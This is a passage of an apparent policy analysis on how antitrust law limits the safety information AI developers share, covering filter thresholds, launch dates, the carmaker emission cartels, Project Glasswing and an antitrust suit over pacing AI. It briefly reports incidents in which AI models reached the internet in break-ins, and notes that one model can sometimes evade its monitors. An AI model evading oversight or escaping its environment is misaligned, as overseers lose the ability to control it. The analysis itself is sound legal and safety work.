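Percentages can reveal a little about costs too. If a filter costs the same to run on a developer's large and small models, but adds 1 percent to the cost of the large one and 5 percent to that of the small one, the small model costs a fifth as much to run. The developer can avoid revealing this ratio by measuring the filter on a model that anyone can download. Cunningham and colleagues do this when they explain why probes need little computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token, while even a small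 separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Any developer can check those figures, and they don't reveal what Claude costs to run.

Refusal rates are also safer to share as a property of the method. Even when the average is one in 2,000, the rate can be much higher for some customers. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biology laboratory might notice the filter much more than a law firm would. If a developer gave its rivals refusal rates for each industry, the rivals' sales staff would know which customers to approach. The developer could instead share a set of harmless biology questions that its filter wrongly blocks, which would be more useful to another safety team.

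### Researchers' pay

Pay needs separate treatment because companies compete to hire researchers as well as to sell models. Suppose a developer plans to offer a safety researcher $900,000 a year but learns that its main rival pays $600,000 for similar work. It may reduce the offer to $650,000. The researcher then loses $250,000 a year, even if the price and quality of both companies' models stay the same. *Todd v. Exxon* concerned this kind of harm. The Agri Stats complaint also alleged that processors could compare wages and benefits by job category while their workers could not see the data.

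A developer can reveal how much it pays its staff without stating any salary. If it says that its safety team has 100 people and a payroll of $60 million, anyone can calculate that they earn an average of $600,000. Headcount alone is less sensitive, but rivals who learned of a plan to hire 40 specialists in biological risk next spring would know which researchers they may soon have to compete for or pay more to keep.

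Organizations that don't compete for customers may still compete for researchers. The evaluator METR doesn't sell a rival to Claude, but it may want to hire the same researchers as Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral party on pay. An accounting firm that doesn't employ AI researchers would be a better choice to run a pay survey, although *Todd* shows that using an outside firm doesn't make such a survey lawful.

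Safety teams rarely need to know what their counterparts earn. Pay could come up if one developer lends another an engineer, as the AI bill would allow, and wants the borrower to cover the cost. The two companies could agree on a flat daily fee that doesn't reveal the engineer's salary, and have it negotiated by people who don't set pay at either company.

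## When is a safeguard technique something companies compete on?

A safeguard is a measure that reduces a model's risk, such as refusal training, an input filter or account monitoring. Customers choose between models partly on how safe and reliable they are, so some technical facts about a safeguard are also facts about product quality. Developers can usually tell one another how a safeguard works, but the antitrust risk rises when they reveal, or agree on, how well each of them will protect its users.

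### Four kinds of safeguard information

| Kind | Example | What a rival learns about the sender's future conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness | A jailbreak prompt that gets past a filter | Usually nothing |
| General method | Checking all requests cheaply and sending only suspicious ones to a larger filter | Little, unless the method makes a new product possible |
| Implementation | The filter's weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data and settings | How strict the sender's product is |
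| Plan | A decision to add the filter in March, or to drop it | What the sender will offer its customers |

A jailbreak prompt alone reveals little about the sender's plans, but the expected date of the fix would show how long a competing product will stay vulnerable.

A general method is also fairly safe to share, because it doesn't show when the sender will use it or in which products. The main exception is a method that removes an obstacle to a new product. For example, a developer that has found a reliable way to stop hidden instructions from hijacking an AI agent may soon sell an agent that can read a customer's email unsupervised.

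An implementation mixes know-how with choices about quality. Many filters give each request a score for how dangerous it looks and block everything above a cut-off. Suppose tests of one filter produce these results:

| Cut-off | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1 in 500 |

Two developers could run this filter and sell noticeably different products. One might set the cut-off at 0.9 to please research laboratories, while the other set it at 0.5 to reassure schools. If they share the software but not the cut-off, each still has to guess how strict the other will be. Running identical copies would also be less safe, because an attacker who defeated one company's filter would have defeated both.

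A plan is the most sensitive of the four because it directly describes the sender's future conduct. If developer A tells developer B that it will drop a strict biology filter in March because customers dislike the refusals, B can drop its own filter without worrying that customers will see B as the careless one. B could also keep its filter and prepare an advertising campaign. Either way, B would be reacting to a decision that A's customers haven't heard about.

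### Competition on safety

Some buyers care a great deal about safeguards. A bank that lets an AI agent read incoming email will want to know how often a hidden instruction could make the agent leak account details. A developer with a better defense can win that bank's business, which gives developers a reason to improve their defenses.

Sharing a defense protects other developers' customers too, but it can reduce the incentive to develop the next one. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on research into a better defense and earn $50 million from it in the year before its competitors caught up. If it had promised to share every new method immediately, it might earn almost nothing from the defense and skip the research. If it could wait six months, it might earn $25 million and still make a profit, although its competitors' customers would be exposed in the meantime. A voluntary exchange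 such as the Frontier Model Forum's lets the developer weigh this tradeoff for each new method.

Lawfare warned in March 2026 that collaboration may face more antitrust uncertainty when it requires access to proprietary safety research or unreleased models.

People disagree about whether competition makes AI safer. Felstead warns that commercial pressure could lead developers to cut safety work to keep up with one another. According to Law360, the EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes combining enforceable minimum standards for everyone with a market that rewards companies for exceeding them.

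Companies are more likely to compete on a safeguard if its failure would hurt their own customers. A bank pays for its own data leaks, so it will shop around for a secure model. But most victims of a biological weapon would not be customers of the company whose model helped to make it, and few customers will pay extra for a filter that protects strangers. Competition is therefore likely to produce better defenses against data leaks than against biological weapons, and cooperation between developers would reduce competition less in the second case.

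Biology filters mainly protect people other than the user. This is a good economic argument for sharing them, but a weak legal defense. Car exhaust also mainly harms people other than the driver, and US and European antitrust enforcers have still treated clean exhaust as something carmakers must compete on.

### The American carmakers

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US federal government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices that reduce exhaust pollution. In 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming they had cooperated to hold the technology back. It listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the department accused the industry of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since as early as 1953.

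In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the government charged automakers with conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from others. In a lawsuit Stan describes, subscribers make a similar claim against four AI developers about the pace of improvement.

Part of the dispute concerned a 1955 agreement under which the carmakers licensed pollution-control patents to one another. Such an agreement can spread a good device quickly, but it can also discourage invention, because a company that has to license its device to every competitor gains less by inventing it first.

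After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, instead of going to trial. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. States, cities and private plaintiffs tried to intervene because a judgment or an admission of guilt would have helped them claim triple damages. The carmakers refused to admit anything, and the judge approved the decree in October 1969.

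The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981, the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to relax the decree. The judge set that agreement aside because they had skipped a legally required procedure that included asking for public comments.

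A looser version took effect a year later. The U.S. District Court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) dropped the general ban on sharing confidential technology and expressly allowed lawful joint research. It still prohibited the carmakers from agreeing to:

- limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution controls
- delay installing them, or restrict one another's decisions about installation dates
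- refrain from filing individual statements with regulators

The trade association also had to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged before the original decree. The reports included one from General Motors on using a charcoal canister to control fuel vapor and one from Ford on ceramic exhaust reactors. Most of the titles describe general methods, test procedures and comments on proposed rules.

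The 1982 version suggests that the Justice Department was by then more worried about carmakers agreeing when to use techniques than about carmakers exchanging them. But enforcement policy had also become more lenient, so the change does not prove the earlier exchanges were harmless.

Later lawsuits also did not settle whether the carmakers had delayed anything. Twenty-two states and many other plaintiffs sued over an alleged sixteen-year conspiracy, and an appeals court dismissed their claims in 1976, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). In an earlier ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the trial judge noted that the plaintiffs were not trying to prove any specific delay.

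### The German carmakers and AdBlue

A European case is more useful to AI developers because officials explained which technical discussions they objected to and which they did not. It concerned diesel cars, which produce harmful nitrogen oxides. Carmakers can remove much of this pollution by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust. Within limits, using more AdBlue removes more of the pollution but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

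From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distances their cars could travel between refills, and exchanged figures for the average consumption they expected, according to *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the European Commission's competition department.

A simple calculation shows why tank sizes mattered. Suppose the companies agreed on a 16-litre tank that had to last 10,000 kilometres:

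16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 litres per 1,000 kilometres

A cleaner car that used 2.4 litres per 1,000 kilometres would need either a refill after about 6,700 kilometres or a 24-litre tank. By agreeing on the tank and the range, the companies would have limited how well their cars could clean their exhaust.

EU law set a minimum standard for emissions, and carmakers could have competed to exceed it. According to DieselNet, the Commission found that the agreement removed the carmakers' uncertainty about whether their competitors would do so. This was the first EU cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets.

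In July 2021, the Commission imposed fines totaling €875,189,000, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. The Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to EFE's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler avoided its entire fine of about €727 million (Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*) because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also reduced every carmaker's fine by 20 percent, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*.

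The competition department saw no reason to investigate eight other topics the companies had discussed. The last column of this table suggests a rough AI equivalent for each:

| Topic | Why the department accepted it | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company entered its own data for each model | Shared filter software with separate settings |
| Focusing joint development on liquid systems | Each company could still develop other technologies | Joint research on one type of filter |
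| Standard filler neck for the tank | Every bottle and pump would fit, at lower cost | Common format for reporting jailbreaks |
| Joint specifications for parts | They set minimums that each company could exceed | Minimum security requirements for suppliers |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could supply every suitable diesel car | Quality standards for shared test data |
| Warnings to refill the tank | Buyers were unlikely to choose a car for its warnings | Standard message when a filter stops a conversation |
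| Network for supplying AdBlue | The cars needed it, and the companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Shared reporting channel that circulates only combined figures |
| Joint position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation | Joint comments on an AI safety bill |

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". The companies could lawfully develop dosing software together, but they could not lawfully agree on how much AdBlue their cars would use.

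### Sharing how, agreeing how well

For AI developers, the dosing software corresponds to a filter's design, and AdBlue consumption to its cut-off. Developers can help one another build a filter that blocks 95 percent of attacks. But if they agree that 80 percent is good enough and that none of them will use the stricter setting, they have limited competition on quality, much as the carmakers did.

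A shared minimum is easier to defend. Six developers could agree to block at least 90 percent of the attacks in a standard test, as long as each remained free to aim for 99 percent and to tell customers about it. The minimum would become a problem if they also assured one another they didn't intend to exceed it.

Sharing forecasts with rivals can create antitrust risk even when nobody makes a promise. The conduct the Commission condemned included the carmakers' exchange of expected AdBlue consumption. The nearest equivalent would be a developer telling its rivals what share of attacks it expects its next filter to block, or how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse.

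The reason for accepting the refill warnings also offers a practical test, which is whether customers would choose a product because of the feature. Few people would choose a chatbot for the wording of its safety message, but a company might well choose one for its resistance to hidden instructions.

The two car cases are imperfect precedents. The American companies admitted nothing, and the European companies settled, so neither group fully contested the charges. The list of accepted topics came from the Commission's staff and was not a formal decision. A US court applying the rule of reason would probably want more evidence of harm to competition than the Commission needed.

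The carmakers also already had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, whereas AI developers often don't know how to build the safeguard they want. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models as good at hacking as its Claude Mythos Preview. Working together to invent a missing safeguard is much easier to justify than agreeing not to use an existing one.

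### Project Glasswing

Anthropic created Project Glasswing in April 2026 because its model Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. The company gave the model to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and dozens of other organizations, instead of releasing it, so that they could repair important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners would share information and best practices with one another where they could, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days.

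Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, warned that the project might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Singh was concerned that 40 powerful companies were exchanging technical data in private and might start to behave alike. Singh also worried about companies outside the group, since Google could secure its browser before its competitors secured theirs, and CrowdStrike would gain an advantage over smaller security firms. Singh thought a court might even treat the arrangement as a group boycott, and found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies qualified.

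The concern about information is the weaker of the two. Most of what the partners had reason to share was known weaknesses and general methods. A competitor can't work out what Microsoft will charge for cloud computing from a flaw in an operating system or a better way to search for such flaws. A list of one partner's unrepaired flaws, with the expected repair date for each product, would be much more useful to a competitor's sales staff.

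Google's access to Mythos Preview itself was probably more sensitive than any exchange about software flaws. Google sells competing AI models, and its engineers could learn about the model's general abilities while using it for security work. Limiting the permitted uses helps only if Google keeps what those engineers learn away from the people who develop and sell Gemini.

The partners had originally asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, but in May Anthropic relaxed the terms, as Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported. Partners may now share findings, best practices, tools and code at their own discretion, according to teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. They can share these with outside security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers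 of open-source software, and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Partners don't have to share anything, so a company outside the group can't demand it.

Anthropic also reports flaws directly to open-source maintainers. By 22 May, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also begun offering the project's search tools to qualifying customers' security teams. Cisco, another partner, had published the specification for its own system.

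In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the lack of details "a big problem" and found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed. Anthropic had explained that maintainers were overloaded, and that researchers normally wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix, before publishing a flaw. That is a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but outsiders must trust Anthropic's totals for a while. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) summarised its work on open-source flaws as of 2 November.

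Sharing findings does less to answer Singh's concern about exclusion. If Google reports a flaw in its own browser, a competing browser company still needs access to Mythos Preview to search its own code with the model. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, and in October it opened a wider program that lets security professionals apply to use its most capable models. Those steps reduce the partners' advantage, but many applicants will have started six months after the partners.

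The boycott theory also requires an agreement to exclude, and Singh offers no evidence that the partners chose which of their competitors could join. If Anthropic had given Google or CrowdStrike a veto over new members, the theory would be much stronger.

Singh recommended asking the Justice Department to review the project. The Department could require the partners to limit their exchanges to security risks, set an end date for exclusive access and check that partners weren't using the model to improve their commercial products. It completed several such reviews quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medicines.

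## Why is release timing more sensitive than most safety facts?

A planned launch date is often the most sensitive fact to come up in a safety discussion because it is a decision about future output. The company supplies none of the new model until launch, so a rival that knows the date knows how long it can sell its own product before facing a stronger one. Most safety facts are less useful to a rival. A jailbreak prompt, for example, reveals a flaw in a model but not what its developer plans to do next.

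### How a date affects competition

Suppose developer A has finished a model and plans eight weeks of safety tests before selling it. If A learns that competitor B will launch a similar model in four weeks, it may cut its tests to three weeks to launch first, leaving customers with a less thoroughly tested product. If A learns that B's launch is five months away, it has less reason to release the new model soon after testing or to lower the price of its current one, so customers may wait longer or pay more.

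A few weeks can matter a great deal. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so at METR's estimated pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the frontier moves ahead by a factor of:

2^(1.4 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.3

A developer that launches six weeks late would face competitors whose models can handle tasks about 30 percent longer than it had planned for.

An agreement on launch dates would also be easier to police than one on prices. A member of a price cartel can cheat by offering secret discounts, which the others may not notice for months. But a model launch is public, so developers who had agreed to wait until March would know immediately if one of them launched in February.

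The comparison with price has limits. Launch dates often slip, so a rival that relies on one may make a bad decision. A date also stops being useful once the model is out. Neither limit makes the date much less sensitive when the launch is three weeks away, since the date is then fairly reliable and a rival still has time to react.

### Four ways a date leaks

Engineers can reveal a launch date without mentioning a launch:

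| Message to a rival | What the rival can work out | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Please don't publish this flaw until our fix ships on 24 November" | The date of the next model, if the fix is part of it | A publication date set by a standing rule |
| "The outside testers have our model for the first half of October" | When the model will be ready, from the sender's usual gap between testing and launch | No message, because the testers can arrange dates with each developer privately |
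| "Our new model has crossed the biology threshold" | That a new model is well advanced, and roughly how long the required safeguards will hold it up | A description of the danger and a way to test for it |
| "Selected security firms will get our model on 5 January" | The date of the general launch, if early access normally lasts a fixed time | An invitation sent only to those firms |

A rival can narrow down a launch date by combining clues, even if each is vague. Suppose a threshold notice on 1 October suggests a launch five to nine weeks after that date, and a test booking suggests eight to twelve weeks after it. Together they point to the week between 26 November and 3 December. A rival that knows the developer's computing power may also be able to estimate when training will end.

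Outside testers need to be particularly careful because several developers may use the same one. If a tester tells developer B that a slot has opened because developer A cancelled, B learns that A's model is probably late. The tester could offer B the slot without saying why it opened.

Early access is harder to keep from rivals because some of them may need it. Google, for example, received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and also sells competing models. A developer that gives a rival early access has to tell it when access will begin, but can share that date with only the rival's security staff and not disclose when everyone else will get the model.

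### Telling, asking and agreeing

A company exchanges information when it tells a rival its own launch date, even if the rival says nothing in return. A plaintiff would struggle to prove an agreement if an engineer mentioned the date once by mistake, but not if two companies updated each other every month.

Asking for a rival's release date becomes an exchange if the rival answers. In *Container*, the box makers broke antitrust law by answering one another's requests for prices. A question can also reveal the sender's own plans. "Will your fix be ready before our January release?" discloses a launch date even if no one replies.

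Agreeing on a delay is much more dangerous, because a court may treat it as a limit on output. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se. The Court made an exception because college football teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. It examined their limits on televised games under the rule of reason and still struck them down. AI developers would find it harder to claim the exception, since each can sell a model without agreeing on a date with the others.

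The companies might have a better argument based on who bears the risk. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a safety test, because the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people who had never bought the product. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court to test that argument. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel thought a business review letter, the Justice Department's written opinion on a proposed plan, would suit the problem. Unlike such a letter, the 2026 AI bill would also protect an agreed delay from customer lawsuits, but only if the companies notified the Department first.

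Section 1 doesn't cover a proposed restriction that nobody accepts, but the FTC can challenge the proposal as an unfair method of competition. In 2006 it brought and settled a case against Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, over remarks its chief executive had made to stock analysts. He had in effect offered to end a price war if the company's only rival did the same.

According to Felstead, Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It argued that pausing alone would mainly change which company was in front. That is a better reason than wanting higher prices, but saying you will act if your competitors do is still the usual form of an offer.

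Agreeing when to publish a flaw is different from agreeing when to sell a model. Two developers that keep a flaw secret for 90 days while each repairs its own product haven't restricted what either can sell. They would create an antitrust problem if they also promised not to launch anything until both had finished their repairs.

### The September 2026 essay and lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow how quickly they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't call for a halt to training.

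Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to admit the outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some forms of this coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third was for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

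Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the call the same day. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.

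On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

The four subscribers filed their lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, on 18 September in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide and ask for triple damages, a court order and a jury trial. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly than they would have under competition.

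According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The same distinction separates a developer's own launch decision from a delay agreed among competitors.

The case concerns an alleged agreement, and the evidence is public statements. According to the complaint, as quoted by Stan, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". An agreement made in public can still be illegal, but the plaintiffs have to show that the executives agreed to do something, rather than just shared an opinion.

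Altman's remark about not waiting looks less damaging in context. He said "the work of providing this confidence" could begin without an exemption, and that work might mean tests or outside inspections as easily as a slowdown. Amodei's mention of a waiver is also ambiguous, since a company that asks for legal permission may be trying to obey the law.

Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms that the companies were talking in private. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask for records of those talks to find out whether anyone discussed launch dates. But if the talks began weeks before 12 September, Amodei's essay was hardly the first offer, which is awkward for the plaintiffs.

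The plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to July, when employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. It says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, which helps show why rivals might want an agreement. But it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, and its signatories were employees, who can't necessarily commit their employers. US law also generally protects rivals that jointly ask the government to act, under a line of cases that began with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

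The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. An obvious first defense would rest on *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just similar behavior by competitors. The companies could also argue that subscribers had lost little in the six days between the essay and the lawsuit. That argument would work better against the claim for damages than against the request for a court order, which would be meant to prevent future harm.

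The case still appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling by early December 2026 on whether the companies made an agreement.

Anthropic has since been careful to describe its own measures as voluntary and unilateral. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, according to Huamani. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption in October as "moat-digging". The phrase implies that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition.

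### A flaw that affects two companies

Suppose that on 1 September, developer A discovers that hidden text on a web page can take control of any AI agent that uses a popular open-source browsing tool. A plans to ship a fix with its next model on 24 November. Developer B plans to launch a new agent, which uses the same tool, on 20 October. Neither company knows the other's release date.

To protect its agent, B needs to know:

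- how the attack works and which versions of the tool are vulnerable
- how to test for the flaw
- how to fix it or block the attack temporarily, if A has found a way
- whether attackers are already using it
- when A will publish the details

Only the last two points concern timing. If attackers are already using the flaw, B has to act immediately. Otherwise, B can tell from the publication date how long it has before many more attackers learn about the flaw. A can leave out its launch date, the name of the model that failed and the fact that its fix is part of a new product.

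A doesn't need to mention B's unreleased agent either. It can send the same warning to every developer that may use the browsing tool, and each can check its own products. Leaving the agent out matters most if A knows about it from another source, such as renting computing power to B.

A should use the same rule to set the publication date for every flaw. If the rule is 90 days, A will publish on 30 November, and B will learn nothing about the launch planned for 24 November. The rule works only if A sticks to it, because if A asked for 84 days this time, B would wonder what was happening on day 84.

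If A's launch slips to 20 December, A may need more time and could ask for a fixed 45-day extension, which would move publication to 14 January. B would learn that A's repair was taking longer than usual, but it wouldn't know the new launch date or whether a model launch was involved.

A neutral coordinator could collect the time each company needs and announce only the longest. With only two companies, A and B, this could still reveal A's answer. If B asked for 60 days and the coordinator announced 110, B would know that A had asked for 110. The coordinator should therefore round the longest time up to the next fixed period, in this case 135 days.

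A has a genuine safety reason to care when B launches. Once B's agent is on sale, attackers can study it, find the flaw and use it against A's customers before A repairs its own product. A might therefore want to ask B to wait until 24 November. Asking would reveal A's launch date, and if B agreed, B's customers would get the agent five weeks late.

Sending B the fix would usually solve the problem without a delay. B has seven weeks to install it before 20 October, and A can add a temporary defense to its current model. If B needs longer, it can launch with the browsing tool switched off or postpone the launch. B should make that decision without consulting A and record its reasons, because a plaintiff would notice a delay that followed a message from a competitor.

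If the flaw has no fix and is so dangerous that neither company should launch, A could tell B about the danger and ask a government agency to deal with the timing. The agency could ask each company for its launch date without sharing it with the other. But if the agency only encouraged A and B to agree on a delay, they could still be sued. They would be much safer if a law required each of them to wait.

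## How much does prior publication lower the risk of a private exchange?

Repeating a published fact to a rival carries very little antitrust risk, because the rival could already have read it. The risk comes from anything the message adds to what is already public, so whoever approves the message needs to know what the company has published. Leading AI developers publish a lot about safety, partly because new laws require it. They leave out many commercially revealing facts about their models, and some of the facts that matter most for safety.

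### What developers already publish

A company's *public baseline* is everything about its safety work that any rival can read without a private exchange. One of the longest documents in Anthropic's baseline is its August *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says it is 186 pages long and that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". New models also come with system cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card, which covers biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model).

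OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a system card and a summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives benchmark scores, including 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

This table compares what the two companies have published in these documents, their incident reports and Anthropic's threat reports:

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
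| Capability | Benchmark scores and test results, but not most of the evidence on how fast its models are improving | Benchmark scores, and the fact that Astra reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability |
| Incidents | Causes and models for four break-ins, but not the victims' names | A long account of the Hugging Face break-in, but not the name of every service involved |
| Banned accounts | Numbers of fraudulent accounts and the methods behind them, but not details that would identify each account | Stricter refusals for users it flags as high-risk, but no number of users in the overview |
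| Compute | Large supply deals, but not the training compute of each model | No training compute in the overview |
| Safeguard methods | Types of monitoring and their general limits, but not some specific weaknesses | Isolation, encryption and monitoring, and the fact that Astra can sometimes evade monitors |
| Safety costs | The extra computing its filters need, as a percentage | "Significant compute cost" for monitoring, with no figure in the overview |
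| Timing | Price and access terms on launch day | A notice before launch that Astra would be available "soon" |

Anthropic deliberately leaves some technical information out of what it publishes. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

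Even so, some of the published information is surprisingly commercial. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report refers to two internal models. Anthropic described one of them, Model 2, as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which would have been sensitive to share privately with OpenAI. Once the report was public, Anthropic's engineers could repeat that comparison to anyone.

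The same report disclosed that a safety filter had left a gap for eleven months without anyone noticing, according to ai.rud.is. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a number of conversations. If both figures describe the same lapse, Anthropic's contractors were having about 12 million conversations a month with its models:

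133 million ÷ 11 ≈ 12 million

That is a clue to how much work Anthropic pays contractors to do, and any competitor can calculate it.

Company filings and public arguments also make information public. In October, Anthropic filed its S-1 for a planned share sale. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a critic, Nathan Calvin, cited $500 billion in compute deals that month and a claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. A rival would learn nothing new from hearing the $500 billion figure at a safety meeting, but it would if Anthropic said how many of the chips would arrive by March.

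### The same claim in public and in private

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

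The private version therefore added precision. From the public sentence, a competitor might have guessed anything from perhaps 1.2 to just under 2. Imagine a project that would have taken 12 months at the old pace:

- At a factor of 1.2, it takes 12 ÷ 1.2 = 10 months.
- At a factor of 1.97, it takes 12 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 6 months.

A four-month difference could easily change a competitor's plans, so Anthropic had good reason not to send competitors the private wording in August. METR has since published the 1.97 figure, so repeating it now would give them no new information.

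### Marking the additions

A private message can be checked line by line against a published incident report, such as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which explains how the company searched its records for models that had reached the internet. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed some transcripts it should have covered. Anthropic discovered these in August while preparing material for METR, and so found the fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages.

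Suppose Anthropic wanted to help a rival run a similar search and drafted a fuller account. The private additions in this table are invented:

| Published | Private addition | What the addition gives a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The first stage looked for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses | The exact search patterns | A better search of its own records |
| An earlier search missed some transcripts | Why the agent missed them | A mistake to avoid |
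| The search covered 481 million transcripts | How many came from each model in each month | A timetable of Anthropic's training and testing |
| Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged | "The review cost us $460,000" | What Anthropic pays to run Claude |
| One of the four models was an internal research model | "It goes on sale in January" | A launch date |

Anthropic should send the first two additions and delete the other three. The rival could then run a better search without learning anything about Anthropic's costs or plans.

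The cost figure also shows that published facts can make a private addition more revealing. The rival can divide $460,000 by the published number of transcripts:

460,000 ÷ 9,200,000 = $0.05

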